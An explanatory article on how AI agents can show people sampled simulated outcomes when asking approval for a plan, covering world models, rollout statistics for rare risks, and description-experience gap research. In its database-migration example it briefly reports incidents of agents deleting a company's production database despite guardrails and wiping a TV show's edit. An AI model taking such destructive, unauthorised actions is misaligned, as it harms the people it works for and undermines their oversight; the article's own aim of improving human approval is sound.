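# Showing sampled outcomes when AI agents ask people to approve a plan

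## What an approval request can show

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and other software to carry out a task over many steps. It can edit files, run commands, fill in forms or send messages. Some of those steps are hard to undo, so many agents stop at certain points to make an approval request, which asks a person to allow, change or refuse what the agent proposes. The approver has to judge something that has not happened yet, and depends on whatever forecast comes with the request. That forecast might be a summary probability, such as "2% risk of data loss", a single narrative of how the agent expects the plan to go, or several simulated runs of the plan, each ending in one possible outcome. An approver decides well when they allow the plans whose risks they would accept with full knowledge, and change or refuse the rest. Whether simulated runs help with that more than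 a probability or a narrative would depend on how people read each form and how good the simulation is.

### Approving an action and approving a plan

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an agent that plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs a person. In its example, Anthropic's model Claude processes photos of receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, identifies the amount and vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim. If the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap that Claude does not know, Claude may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If the person agrees, Claude takes the policy into account in its plan and continues.

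The simplest approval request covers one action. For example, a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. A task with dozens of actions produces so many prompts that people stop paying attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most per-action prompts with an automated check by a second model, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

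Plan-level approval is one decision about a whole sequence of steps. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan, but normally can't edit anything until the user agrees. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can approve the plan and let the agent run under the automated check, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. According to xAI's documentation, Grok Build, another coding agent, keeps plan review on even for users who have turned off approval of single actions. Plan approval has also spread beyond programming. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) studied *Plan Mode* for spreadsheets with 24 people, and the mode is now a feature of Microsoft's Excel Copilot.

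A plan is harder to judge than a single command because the person approving it has to think beyond immediate effects to how effects build up, including at steps whose starting conditions depend on what happened earlier. The usual list of steps gives little help with this because, as Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) point out in *Waypoint*, it sets out what the agent intends to do without marking which steps rest on guesses. One of the ten software practitioners they interviewed described a plan that was impossible because a network restriction ruled out the connection it relied on. The only record of that restriction was deep in another team's wiki.

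Approval also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the plan. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, in which the agents often departed from the plans in their instructions. So a forecast for an approver has to cover both the listed steps and what the agent is likely to do when one goes wrong.

### World models and rollouts

Forecasting a plan requires something that predicts what follows from each action. This is the world model. It can be an ordinary simulator or, increasingly, a language model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents one that the Qwen Team trained on more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other software. The model receives the history so far and the agent's next action, and generates the response that the real system would return. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) writes the same idea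 as

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid d, h_t, a_t)$$

where $d$ is a description of the system, $h_t$ the history, $a_t$ the action, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ the predicted response. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws the response from a distribution, so the same action can lead to different responses on different draws.

In one prompt, the Qwen Team asks for a simulation of someone installing a large software package on a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space. The download should reach 100%, but unpacking should then fail for lack of space. An approver would like to see this kind of failure before saying yes. The team also lists irreversible operations among the cases where a simulation can replace real execution.

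Such a prediction can miss what matters in at least two ways. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* notes that deleting a file can change a system without producing any informative output. A model that works from visible responses may therefore lose track of the damage. A real system may also be too large to describe in one prompt, and *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) warns that the description may then omit the evidence that determines what happens next. How often current models predict correctly has to be measured.

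A rollout is one simulated run of a plan from start to outcome. The word comes from backgammon. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 2025), a 1990s paper posted only recently, explains that players "roll out" a position by playing it to the end many times, with new dice each time and a fixed policy choosing the moves for both sides. The average result is an estimate of the position's value. This is Monte Carlo sampling, which means estimating something by drawing random cases and averaging or counting them. It is useful only when chance or missing information affects the outcome, because one run would be enough if every step were certain.

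Tesauro and Galperin needed rollouts only for the average, and could require some 10,000 games to separate two good moves. No one had to look at the games. An approval request that displays rollouts puts the individual games in front of a person, who will see far fewer of them. (Terms vary here. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, keeps "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment and "rollout" for what a model simulates, but many writers call both trajectories.)

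### One request in three forms

Suppose an AI agent managing an online shop's systems asks to migrate the customer database to a new server tonight. In 90% of cases, the migration goes cleanly. In 8%, it corrupts data, and the agent restores everything from backup after a two-hour outage. In 2%, it corrupts data and the backup is unusable, so the shop loses data permanently.

The figures are invented, but similar events have been reported. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that a coding agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and ended up deleting the production database. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (October 2026) describes an incident similar to the 2% case, in which an agent reportedly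 wiped the finished season of a Swedish television show and the backup system had also failed. The broadcaster attributed the loss to "the human factor".

Two uncertain facts are enough to produce all three outcomes. The migration corrupts data one time in ten, and when it does, the backup turns out to be unusable one time in five:

$$0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.08 \qquad\qquad 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02$$

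Assume too that the state of the backup has nothing to do with the corruption. Then the backup is bad on one night in five whatever happens, and on the clean nights no one finds out. A set of rollouts comes about like this:

1. Fix the plan. The agent will copy the tables at 1 a.m., check the copy, switch the shop over, and restore the backup if the check finds corruption. The fallback is part of the plan.
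2. Sample the uncertain facts. One random draw decides whether the copy corrupts data (a 10% chance) and another whether the backup is unusable (20%). Both answers then hold for the whole run. Otherwise the backup could be sound at one step and broken at the next.
3. Simulate each step in order, with the world model supplying the result of one step before the agent takes the next.
4. Record the outcome, along with the facts behind it.
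5. Repeat with the same plan and new draws.

The two draws involve different kinds of uncertainty. Whether the migration will corrupt data is still unsettled when the request arrives, but the backup is already either sound or broken, and the 20% reflects only that nobody has checked it. An approver who realises this can do better than a plain yes or no by approving on condition that the agent first restores the backup to a spare machine and postpones the migration if the restore fails. If that test is reliable, the 2% risk falls almost to zero.

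As probabilities, the request might read:

> Migrate the customer database tonight. 90%: clean migration. 8%: two-hour outage, no data lost. 2%: permanent data loss.

As a single narrative:

> I will copy the tables at 1 a.m., when traffic is lowest, check the copy and switch the shop over by about 2. If the check finds corrupted data, I will restore the backup, which takes two hours. Customers should notice nothing in the morning.

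And as ten rollouts:

| Run | Copy | Backup | How the night ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | Sound | Shop on the new server at 1:50 |
| 2 | Sound | Sound | Shop on the new server at 2:05 |
| 3 | Sound | Unusable | Shop on the new server at 1:45 |
| 4 | Sound | Sound | Shop on the new server at 1:55 |
| 5 | Sound | Sound | Shop on the new server at 2:20 |
| 6 | Corrupted | Sound | Shop offline from 2:00 to 4:00, all data recovered |
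| 7 | Sound | Sound | Shop on the new server at 1:50 |
| 8 | Sound | Unusable | Shop on the new server at 2:10 |
| 9 | Sound | Sound | Shop on the new server at 1:40 |
| 10 | Sound | Sound | Shop on the new server at 2:00 |

Of the three, only the probabilities show the approver the 2%. But they don't show that the backup is the weak point, or that anyone could check it. The narrative accurately describes the most likely night and includes the fallback, but it leaves out the case where the fallback fails. A story about permanent loss would also describe a possible night, and the approver couldn't tell from the text of either story how typical it was.

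No run in this set ends in permanent loss, which is the usual result when each of ten runs has a 2% chance of it. How many runs an approver needs is a separate calculation. Runs 3 and 8 end well but have useless backups, so an approver who reads the backup column can see that the backups are unreliable. Under these assumptions, about 90% of ten-run sets would include at least one run like these. An interface that showed only the last column would leave this information out.

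All three forms can come from the same world model. The percentages might be counts from several thousand rollouts that the approver never sees. In that case, the ten runs on the screen are not an independent check on the 2%. If the model is wrong about the backup, all three forms will contain the same error.

### Showing consequences before the decision

Before AI agents arrived, interface designers were already recommending previews of an action's consequences. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) sets out design rules for AI products, and Microsoft maintains a library of patterns for applying such rules. *Pattern 16A* in that library recommends showing users the consequences of an action before they take it, through a description or a "simulation/preview", when the stakes are high or the action can't easily be undone. It also warns against setting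 vague or misleading expectations.

The advice applies to agents' plans only by analogy. Its parent guideline, Microsoft's *Convey the consequences of user actions*, is about how a user's behaviour changes what the AI system does later. For example, tagging one person in a photo app affects other photos.

Such previews are generally called feedforward, which *Feedforward in Generative AI* (Min and Xia, 2025) defines as design that helps users anticipate outcomes before they act. The paper's sketch for web agents shows a cursor where the agent will click next, but not the result of the click. *Foresee* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to previewing results. In a painting task, its system can show why a sun drawn on the background layer will be hard to move later. But the 24 people in the study were doing the tasks themselves, and each preview showed a possible consequence without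 indicating how often it would occur.

*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, March 2026) applies the idea to approval requests under the name "simulation-in-the-loop". He and Lim object that an agent can search a tree of possible actions while the person approving sees only one path and has to imagine the rest. They propose letting both explore simulated futures before anyone commits.

In an example about a multi-city trip, the agent proposes Path A, a cheap itinerary with a one-hour layover. A user who sees only this plan might well approve it. With simulation, the user also sees that Path A has a 30% risk of delay and can compare it with other options. Path B has a later flight and a longer layover, with no delay risk, and costs $50 more. Path D goes to a different airport, an option the user had not considered.

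Designers have three choices to make, according to He and Lim. Depth is how far ahead the simulation runs. A longer simulation can reveal later damage, but its errors compound and there is more to read. In the database example, a rollout that stopped at 2 a.m. would not show corruption that surfaced on Monday. Breadth is how many futures to show. Showing only one invites tunnel vision, while showing a large number overwhelms people. Granularity is the level of detail. Executing the code is informative but slow, while a language model's sketch is quick but may omit or invent things.

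The paper acknowledges several difficulties. Simulation is feasible for games and code but much harder in open-ended settings, and a language model that imagines its own future may hallucinate, skip dependencies or be too optimistic. Someone also has to decide which futures deserve attention. Comparing several futures takes effort, and a user who cannot fit them into the decision ends up with more noise. This is a perspective paper with no user study, so it offers an argument and a vocabulary but no evidence that people make better approval decisions when they see simulated futures.

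Their figure also mixes up alternative plans with the possible outcomes of a single plan. Paths A, B and D are different plans, and the traveller chooses among them. Rollouts of one plan are different ways it could turn out, which no one gets to choose. The figure reduces everything that might happen on Path A to a single probability, 30%. The equivalent for the database would be to show tonight's migration beside one on Sunday, after a test of the backup. That comparison may well be more useful to the approver than any forecast of tonight's plan alone, since 2% is easier to judge next to an alternative. But it doesn't settle whether seeing ten runs of tonight's plan would help the approver more than seeing the 2% probability.

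The difference matters particularly for He and Lim's advice to filter out futures that are trivial or nearly identical. This is sensible for plans, because two flights five minutes apart do not need separate branches. But for rollouts of a single plan, how often an outcome repeats indicates how likely it is. If the table above kept only one run for each kind of ending, the approver would see one clean night and one outage, which looks like an even chance.

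## What a handful of samples can and cannot tell an approver

### How often a small set misses a rare outcome

The database migration had a 2% chance of permanent data loss, yet none of the ten rollouts in the table ended that way. If each run has probability $p$ of reaching a given outcome, and the runs are independent draws, then a set of $n$ runs misses the outcome with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

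If data loss occurs in 2% of runs, the chance that a set of ten runs contains no loss is $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$. A 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once requires 149 runs (the smallest $n$ for which $0.98^n \le 0.05$), and few people would read 149 accounts of one night's work before approving it.

The other 18% of sets make the risk look too high. Nearly all of them contain exactly one loss, which looks like a 10% risk, five times the true figure. A set of ten runs can't show a 2% risk because each run counts for ten percentage points.

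Small sets also distort risks that are less rare. In *Decisions from experience*, Hertwig and Pleskac (2010) work through ten draws of an event with a 10% chance, the same as the chance that the migration corrupts data. The event never appears in 35% of such sets, appears once in 39%, and appears more than once in 26%. The average over many sets is correct, but a single set is more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it. People also miss rare outcomes when they can choose how much to sample. In *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008) let people sample two gambles for as long as they liked. The median was 11 draws, and in half of the trials people never saw the rare outcome.

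The usual measure of how far a sampled share strays from the true probability is the standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If each run has a 10% chance of corruption and the approver sees 20 runs, the standard error of the observed rate is about 6.7 percentage points. Roughly three-quarters of sets of 20 contain one, two or three corrupted runs, so the approver may read the risk as 5%, 10% or 15% depending on luck. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

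For a rare outcome, an error of a few percentage points can be larger than the risk itself. With ten runs, the standard error for the 2% chance of data loss is 4.4 percentage points. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on estimating rare events, gives a rule of thumb that it takes about $100/p$ runs to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the probability $p$, which is about 5,000 runs for the data loss.

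The standard error is no help to an approver who sees ten clean runs. Putting the observed share of zero into the formula gives an error of zero, as if the matter were certain. Medical researchers have the same problem when a small trial produces no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the highest risk that is still compatible with $n$ clean results:

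$$1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Ten clean rollouts give an upper limit of 26%, so on their own they can't rule out a one-in-four chance of disaster. Getting the limit below 2% takes 149 clean runs, the same number as before, because the equation is the same. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the "rule of three", a shortcut that puts the limit at about $3/n$. The same guide also raises the question of how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before they reported none. For rollouts, thoroughness depends partly on how far ahead each run goes.

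### When a few runs are enough

An approver has to choose whether to allow, change or refuse a plan, and a rough picture of the risk is sometimes enough for that. *One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) studies someone who chooses between two actions by imagining a few possible states of the world and taking the action that works best in most of them. For example, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might picture the traffic a few times. Most of the improvement over guessing comes from the first sample. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, and acting takes less than ten times as long as imagining one sample, the best policy over many decisions is to use a single sample each time.

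Hertwig and Pleskac's simulations suggest the same. They generated 1,000 pairs of random gambles and assumed that a person always picks the gamble with the higher sample average. With one draw from each gamble, the person picks the better one about 60% of the time, and with seven draws, 81% of the time. Going from ten draws to twenty adds only two percentage points.

Neither result applies to the database migration. In Vul and colleagues' model, every wrong choice is equally bad, so the driver only needs to know which action is usually right. Approving the migration is right on at least 90% of nights, and an approver who followed the majority of runs would approve it however many runs they saw. In Hertwig and Pleskac's simulations, the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no payoff exceeded 100, so severe but unlikely losses rarely arose.

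In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu consider choices where one unlikely outcome outweighs everything else. Their first example is Russian roulette with a six-round revolver. Someone who simulates the game with its true odds and averages the results needs 51 simulated games to decline at least 99.99% of the time. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, they need almost 700,000 simulations to have an even chance of seeing it at least once.

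The migration falls between these cases. Suppose a clean night is worth 1 point to the shop, a two-hour outage costs 2 and permanent loss costs 100. The expected value of approving is then

$$0.90 \times 1 - 0.08 \times 2 - 0.02 \times 100 = -1.26$$

and the approver should refuse or change the plan. An approver who averages ten rollouts will nevertheless approve about 81% of the time, because the loss usually doesn't appear and a few outages can't outweigh the clean runs. The same approver would refuse every time after reading "2% permanent data loss" and doing the sum.

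Sampling noise also makes plans harder to compare. Suppose the agent offers two migrations, each with a 10% chance of corruption, and shows ten separate rollouts of each. The two sets will contain different numbers of corrupted runs about 69% of the time, so the approver may prefer one plan even though the risks are equal. *Variance reduction* (Owen, 2018) describes a remedy called common random numbers. The simulator draws the uncertain facts once and runs both plans against them, so if run 3 of one plan encounters a bad backup, run 3 of the other does too. Differences between the sets then come mostly from the plans.

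### What whole runs add to separate probabilities

Besides adding one to an outcome's count, each rollout records which events happened together, in what order and when. A list of separate probabilities leaves this out.

Take a shop whose backup is better than the one in the original example and is unusable only 5% of the time. The request states a 10% risk of corruption and a 5% risk of a bad backup. The shop loses its data only if both happen, and the two figures don't settle how likely that is. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

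$$\max\bigl(0,\,P(A)+P(B)-1\bigr) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min\bigl(P(A),\,P(B)\bigr)$$

so the chance of losing the data lies anywhere from 0 to 5%. If the failures are independent, it is $0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.5\%$. If one faulty disk controller damages both the copy and the backup, it could be close to 5%. The 2% in the original example rested on the same assumption of independence, and without it the 10% and 20% given there would allow anything from 0 to 10%.

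A summary can easily include the chance of both failures when there are only two facts to cover. But fully describing ten yes-or-no facts takes 1,023 separate probabilities, which nobody would write out or read. Each rollout instead simulates one combination of those facts and what follows from it.

Ten rollouts are still too few to show an approver how strongly the failures are linked. If the chance of both failures occurring together is 5%, a set of ten runs will contain no double failure 60% of the time. If the chance is 0.5%, that figure is 95%, so a set with no double failure does little to distinguish the two cases. With 100 runs, the figures are 0.6% and 61%, and a set with no double failure would be good evidence against a strong link. Rollouts can reveal a link only if the world model includes it. The procedure in the database example drew the corruption and the state of the backup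 separately, so its rollouts could only reflect the assumption that the two were independent.

A plan can take longer than expected even when nothing fails. In his lecture on rare events, Owen describes a software project with ten tasks, some of which can't start until others finish. If every task takes its planned time, the project takes 15 days. When Owen lets each task's duration vary at random around the same average, the simulated project takes about 18 days on average, with a long tail of much later finishes. A task that depends on several others can't start until the slowest one finishes, so delays accumulate and early finishes often don't help. Someone who saw only the ten average durations would underestimate the project's average length by about three days.

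The order of a plan's steps can change how much damage a failure does. Suppose the copied tables have a 10% chance of being corrupted in either of two plans. If the agent checks the tables before it switches the shop to the new server, restoring the backup takes two hours. If it switches first, customers place orders on the new server, and restoring the 1 a.m. backup erases those orders.

A rollout may also show a consequence that the agent would have left off a list of risks because it never considered it. For example, when a simulator runs the plan step by step, the restore might restart the shop's email queue and resend last week's delivery notices to every customer. The rollout can show this only if the world model represents the email queue.

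### What an ideal reasoner would gain

One general argument against expecting much from samples is that they would teach nothing to an approver who has the full probability distribution over outcomes, knows how much each outcome is worth, and reasons perfectly. Such an approver already knows how often each outcome would occur. Any benefit from samples must therefore come from something the summary left out or from the limits of human readers.

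*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a measurement. In its main example, someone decides whether to salt a car park overnight. Salting on a night that stays above freezing loses 10 points, and failing to salt on a freezing night loses 100. The forecast low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies, so the chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often. A perfect reasoner who sees only the forecast low never salts and loses an average of 7.96 points a night. If the display also shows the uncertainty, the same reasoner salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses an average of 5.69. The result is the same for a printed interval, a shaded band or a hypothetical outcome plot, an animated chart where each frame shows one draw.

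The animation matches the other displays only if the viewer never stops watching. Wu and colleagues note in a footnote that a rational agent would spend "infinite time" on it. Ten samples are less useful to an ideal reasoner than the distribution they came from. In the car park example, a perfect reasoner who sees ten simulated nights, each marked only "freezing" or "not freezing", does best by salting whenever at least one of them freezes, and loses about 6.75 points, which is roughly half of the available improvement.

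The argument is sound, but approval requests often don't meet its conditions. The car park offers two fixed actions, whereas an approver can also change the plan. The three percentages in the original request cover every ending, but they give even a perfect reasoner no reason to ask for a test of the backup. The backup column in the table of rollouts does provide a reason, but so would one extra sentence: "Every permanent loss involves an unusable backup, and nobody has tested ours." The gain therefore comes from the information rather than from the use of samples. A fair experiment would have to give both groups of approvers the same facts.

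An approver may also not know how bad an outcome is. "Two-hour outage" may mean little to them until they read a rollout in which the warehouse can't print labels before the morning collection. They would learn this just as well from one detailed example of each outcome as from samples that show the outcomes in their true proportions.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument takes the distribution as given. The 2% comes from a world model, and the approver may know things that the model leaves out. If a rollout has the agent restoring data from a server that the shop scrapped last month, the approver learns that the model is out of date and that its percentages deserve less trust. The approver couldn't learn this from the 2% alone. Even a perfect reasoner could benefit from seeing the rollout, because it shows an assumption behind the number.

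Displays that are equally informative to an ideal reasoner can differ greatly in how useful they are to people. Wu and colleagues also analyse an experiment on bus arrival times in which one group saw only the average predicted arrival. Under their framework, this was full information, because every forecast in the experiment happened to have a different average. A perfect reasoner could therefore work out the rest of the forecast from the average, but no passenger could.

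Samples are not necessarily better than other displays. In a fantasy-sports experiment that Wu and colleagues reanalysed, four kinds of chart carried the same information, but people's probability judgments retained the least of it when the chart showed animated draws. This was probably because viewers stopped watching too soon.

### Making rare outcomes visible

A designer can oversample the 2% outcome so that it appears in a small set, but the set then overstates the risk unless the runs are weighted to correct for this.

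The simplest method is stratified sampling. The designer divides the possible nights into groups, or strata, samples each one separately and weights the results by the true probability of the stratum. In the notation of Owen's lecture on variance reduction, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \sum_{j} \omega_j \,\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} f(x_{ij})$$

where $\omega_j$ is the probability of stratum $j$, $n_j$ is the number of runs from it, and $f(x_{ij})$ is 1 if run $i$ in that stratum ends in the outcome and 0 otherwise. For the original migration, five runs might come from nights with a sound copy ($\omega = 0.9$) and five from nights with a corrupted one ($\omega = 0.1$). The chance of seeing at least one permanent loss rises from 18% to 67%, and the standard error of the estimated risk falls from 4.4 points to 1.8. If one of the five corrupted nights ends in loss, the estimate is $0.1 \times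 1/5 = 2\%$. Without the weights, the approver would see corruption in half the runs and loss in a tenth of them. So the display needs a label on each group: "these five stand for 90% of nights" and "these five stand for 10%".

Importance sampling changes the odds inside the simulator. The designer draws runs from a distribution $q$ in which trouble is more common than in the real distribution $p$, and gives each run the weight $w = p/q$:

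$$\hat\mu_q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

Suppose the simulator makes both corruption and a bad backup as likely as a coin toss. The four kinds of night then appear equally often, with very different weights:

| Copy | Backup | True chance | Share of simulated runs | Weight of each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 72% | 25% | 2.88 |
| Sound | Unusable | 18% | 25% | 0.72 |
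| Corrupted | Sound | 8% | 25% | 0.32 |
| Corrupted | Unusable | 2% | 25% | 0.08 |

About 94% of ten-run sets now include a permanent loss. If each loss is weighted by 0.08, two losses in ten runs give an estimated risk of $2 \times 0.08 / 10 = 1.6\%$, and three give 2.4%. An approver who counted the losses without weighting them would think the risk was 20% or 30%.

The set of samples that is best for calculating a plan's value can badly mislead a person who looks at it. Lieder and colleagues show that the most accurate estimate comes from sampling each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its value lies from the average. With the point values used earlier, nearly half the sampled runs would end in permanent loss. A computer can correct for this exactly, but a person shown ten runs, five of them catastrophic, would have to treat those five together as a 2% risk.

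Importance sampling can also fail. Owen's project ran past 70 days in only two of 10,000 ordinary simulations. To study such delays, he first made all ten tasks take four times as long, but a single run ended up with 43% of the total weight, and the 10,000 runs were worth only about as much as five equally weighted ones. Slowing only the four tasks that determine the finish date worked much better. With 200,000 runs, he estimated the probability at 0.0032%, about a sixth of the 0.02% rate in the ordinary simulations.

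One safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the ordinary distribution. If half come from it, no run can have a weight above 2. But Owen notes that a designer can oversample only the failure mechanisms "that we know of". In the example, someone had to suspect the backup before the simulator could make it fail more often.

Language-model simulators make this harder, because they may have no single setting that makes trouble more likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) shift a model's internal activations so that harmful answers become more common, then weight the answers to correct for the shift. Their estimates match those from plain sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged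 and repeatedly move more of the sampling to unfinished outputs that seem likely to lead to the rare event. Both papers estimate how often a model produces bad text, so their methods remain untested on simulated plans. Such methods could reduce the computation behind the percentage on an approval request, but Angell and colleagues' example of a one-in-10,000 event still takes 500 samples, more than an approver could read.

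The remaining option is to show ordinary rollouts and put the worst case in a separate panel. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise says that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". A worst-case panel on its own therefore shows only that a search found a failure, not how likely that failure is.

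How bad the panel looks also depends on how hard the designer searched. The worst of 10,000 runs will usually look worse than the worst of ten for the same plan. For the migration, a usable label would be "Permanent data loss: about 1 night in 50, estimated from 5,000 simulated nights." If the run came from a search that was steered towards disaster and kept no weights, there is no frequency to report, and the label should give the probability as unknown.

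## Experiments on learning a risk by watching simulated outcomes

Simulated experience means learning a risk by watching outcomes drawn one after another instead of reading their probabilities. An approver who watches several hundred simulated migrations could learn much the same thing as one who reads "2% permanent data loss". For about twenty years, psychologists have tested whether people who learn a risk in these two ways also make similar choices. They have mostly used small gambles for money, and more recently investments and medicines. None of these experiments involved an AI agent, but they are the closest evidence there is on simulated experience.

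### The description–experience gap

In the usual set-up, a person chooses between two gambles. One group reads what each gamble pays and how likely each payment is. The other group isn't told this and instead gets two buttons, one for each gamble. Each press shows one outcome drawn from that gamble. Presses are free and earn nothing. People in this group can press for as long as they like before making a single choice that counts.

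Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev ran the best-known version in 2004. Its results appear in a 2018 meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. These are the shares of people who took the gamble instead of the certain amount:

| Gamble | Certain alternative | Took the gamble after reading | Took the gamble after sampling |
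|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

The last row is the closest to an approval request. The gamble loses 3.2 on average, slightly more than the certain loss. About a third of readers took it, compared with nearly three-quarters of samplers. In all four problems, the rare outcome influenced samplers less than it influenced readers. This difference between choices made after reading probabilities and after sampling outcomes is called the description–experience gap.

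Wulff and colleagues pooled 80 data sets, with more than 6,000 people and 70,000 choices. Choices based on described odds and choices based on sampled outcomes differed by 9.7 percentage points on average. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, it nearly disappeared on the same measure. An ordinary yes-or-no approval looks more like a choice with a certain option, because refusing a plan often leaves things as they are. Choosing whether to run a migration tonight or on Sunday looks more like a choice between two risky options.

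### Small samples and the weighting of what people saw

Much of the gap arises because people stop sampling early. In the pooled data, people took a median of 20 draws across both options, and in 36% of trials they never saw at least one possible outcome. In the 2004 experiment, the median was 15 draws. Someone who took seven of those from the gamble in the last row had a 48% chance of never seeing the loss of 32. Anyone who didn't see it had reason to take the gamble, because the choice appeared to be between losing nothing and losing 3.

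People also choose as if an incomplete sample were complete. A median of 89% of choices went to the option with the better sample average when the sample had left out an outcome, compared with 66% when it contained every outcome. People who read about the options instead of sampling them chose the one with the higher expected value only 55% of the time. Small samples also exaggerate the differences between options. The options' average payoffs differed by about 40% in the samples and 19% in the descriptions. An approver who sees ten runs without a problem may therefore find the decision easy partly because the runs left out a bad outcome.

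It is harder to tell whether people also give too little weight to rare outcomes they did see. Researchers have tried to remove sampling error by requiring 100 draws, by arranging the draws to match the true probabilities, or by giving readers the exact frequencies that a sampler had seen. In these attempts, the gap still averaged 14.8 points, with individual results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Wulff and colleagues also searched the old data for trials where the sampled frequency was close to the true one, and found a gap in five of the six problems with enough trials to check. One possible cause is that people rely too much on their latest draws. Of 21 studies that looked for this, ten found it, nine didn't, and two found that early draws mattered more.

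But Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues report in *The reversed description-experience gap* that the gap reversed in two reanalyses and three new experiments once they controlled for sampling bias. In the supplement to Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur's *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, rare outcomes influenced readers more than samplers in an initial experiment, but less in the next.

*An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2020) is the most careful attempt to separate the causes of the gap. Its 198 participants chose between sums of money and gambles on decks of coloured cards. One group read the percentages. A second group turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and had an on-screen record of every card. Of three more groups, one had no record, one didn't know that it had seen the whole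 deck, and one saw only 18 of the 40 cards.

The overall gap was 9.35 points, very close to the average in the meta-analysis. The only cause that was statistically significant by itself was a sample in which the rare card turned up less often than it should. Each missing feature did shift choices in the expected direction, though, and with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect smaller effects. Memory may be one of the smaller causes. In the model Cubitt and colleagues fitted to the choices, people treated a 2.5% chance of winning as about 10% if they had read it, 4% if they had seen every card and kept the record, and 2% if they had seen every card without a record.

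The effect of missed outcomes is well established, but it is unclear whether an approver who does see one bad run in fifty will give it too much or too little weight.

The card experiment also suggests that the way rollouts appear on the screen matters. A table of ten rollouts stays in view, like the record of cards, so people can recount them. The table is in effect a written description of a small sample, so people don't have to remember the outcomes, but the sampling error remains. An interface that played the rollouts one at a time would be closer to what psychologists mean by simulated experience.

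A series of finance experiments compared showing participants information about several assets all at once with showing it in sequence. When participants saw everything at once, they were drawn to assets that usually did worse than others but occasionally did far better. When they saw it in sequence, they overwhelmingly picked assets that did better more consistently. Preferences shifted by 40 percentage points, and the difference disappeared when the researchers manipulated attention and memory. The rare outcomes in these experiments were gains. If rare losses work the same way, people would be more likely to overlook a single disastrous run in a sequence than in a table.

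### Where simulated experience helped

The gap shows that people choose differently after sampling, but not that they judge better. Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, proposed a rule for predicting when they will. People should do better with a description if it is easy to understand and the experience is misleading ("wicked"). Simulation may be better if the description is opaque and the experience is representative ("kind"). In an earlier version of the work, *Experiencing simulated outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2010) point out that people keep track of frequencies well when they meet events one after another. A simulation lets them use that ability.

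They tested the idea in two experiments. In one, people with and without statistical training answered seven well-known probability problems, both with and without simulated outcomes. In the other, people drew conclusions about an investment from a regression analysis, a statistical summary of how one quantity changes with others. In both experiments, even people with no statistical training reached accurate answers after watching simulated outcomes, and many preferred to get the information that way.

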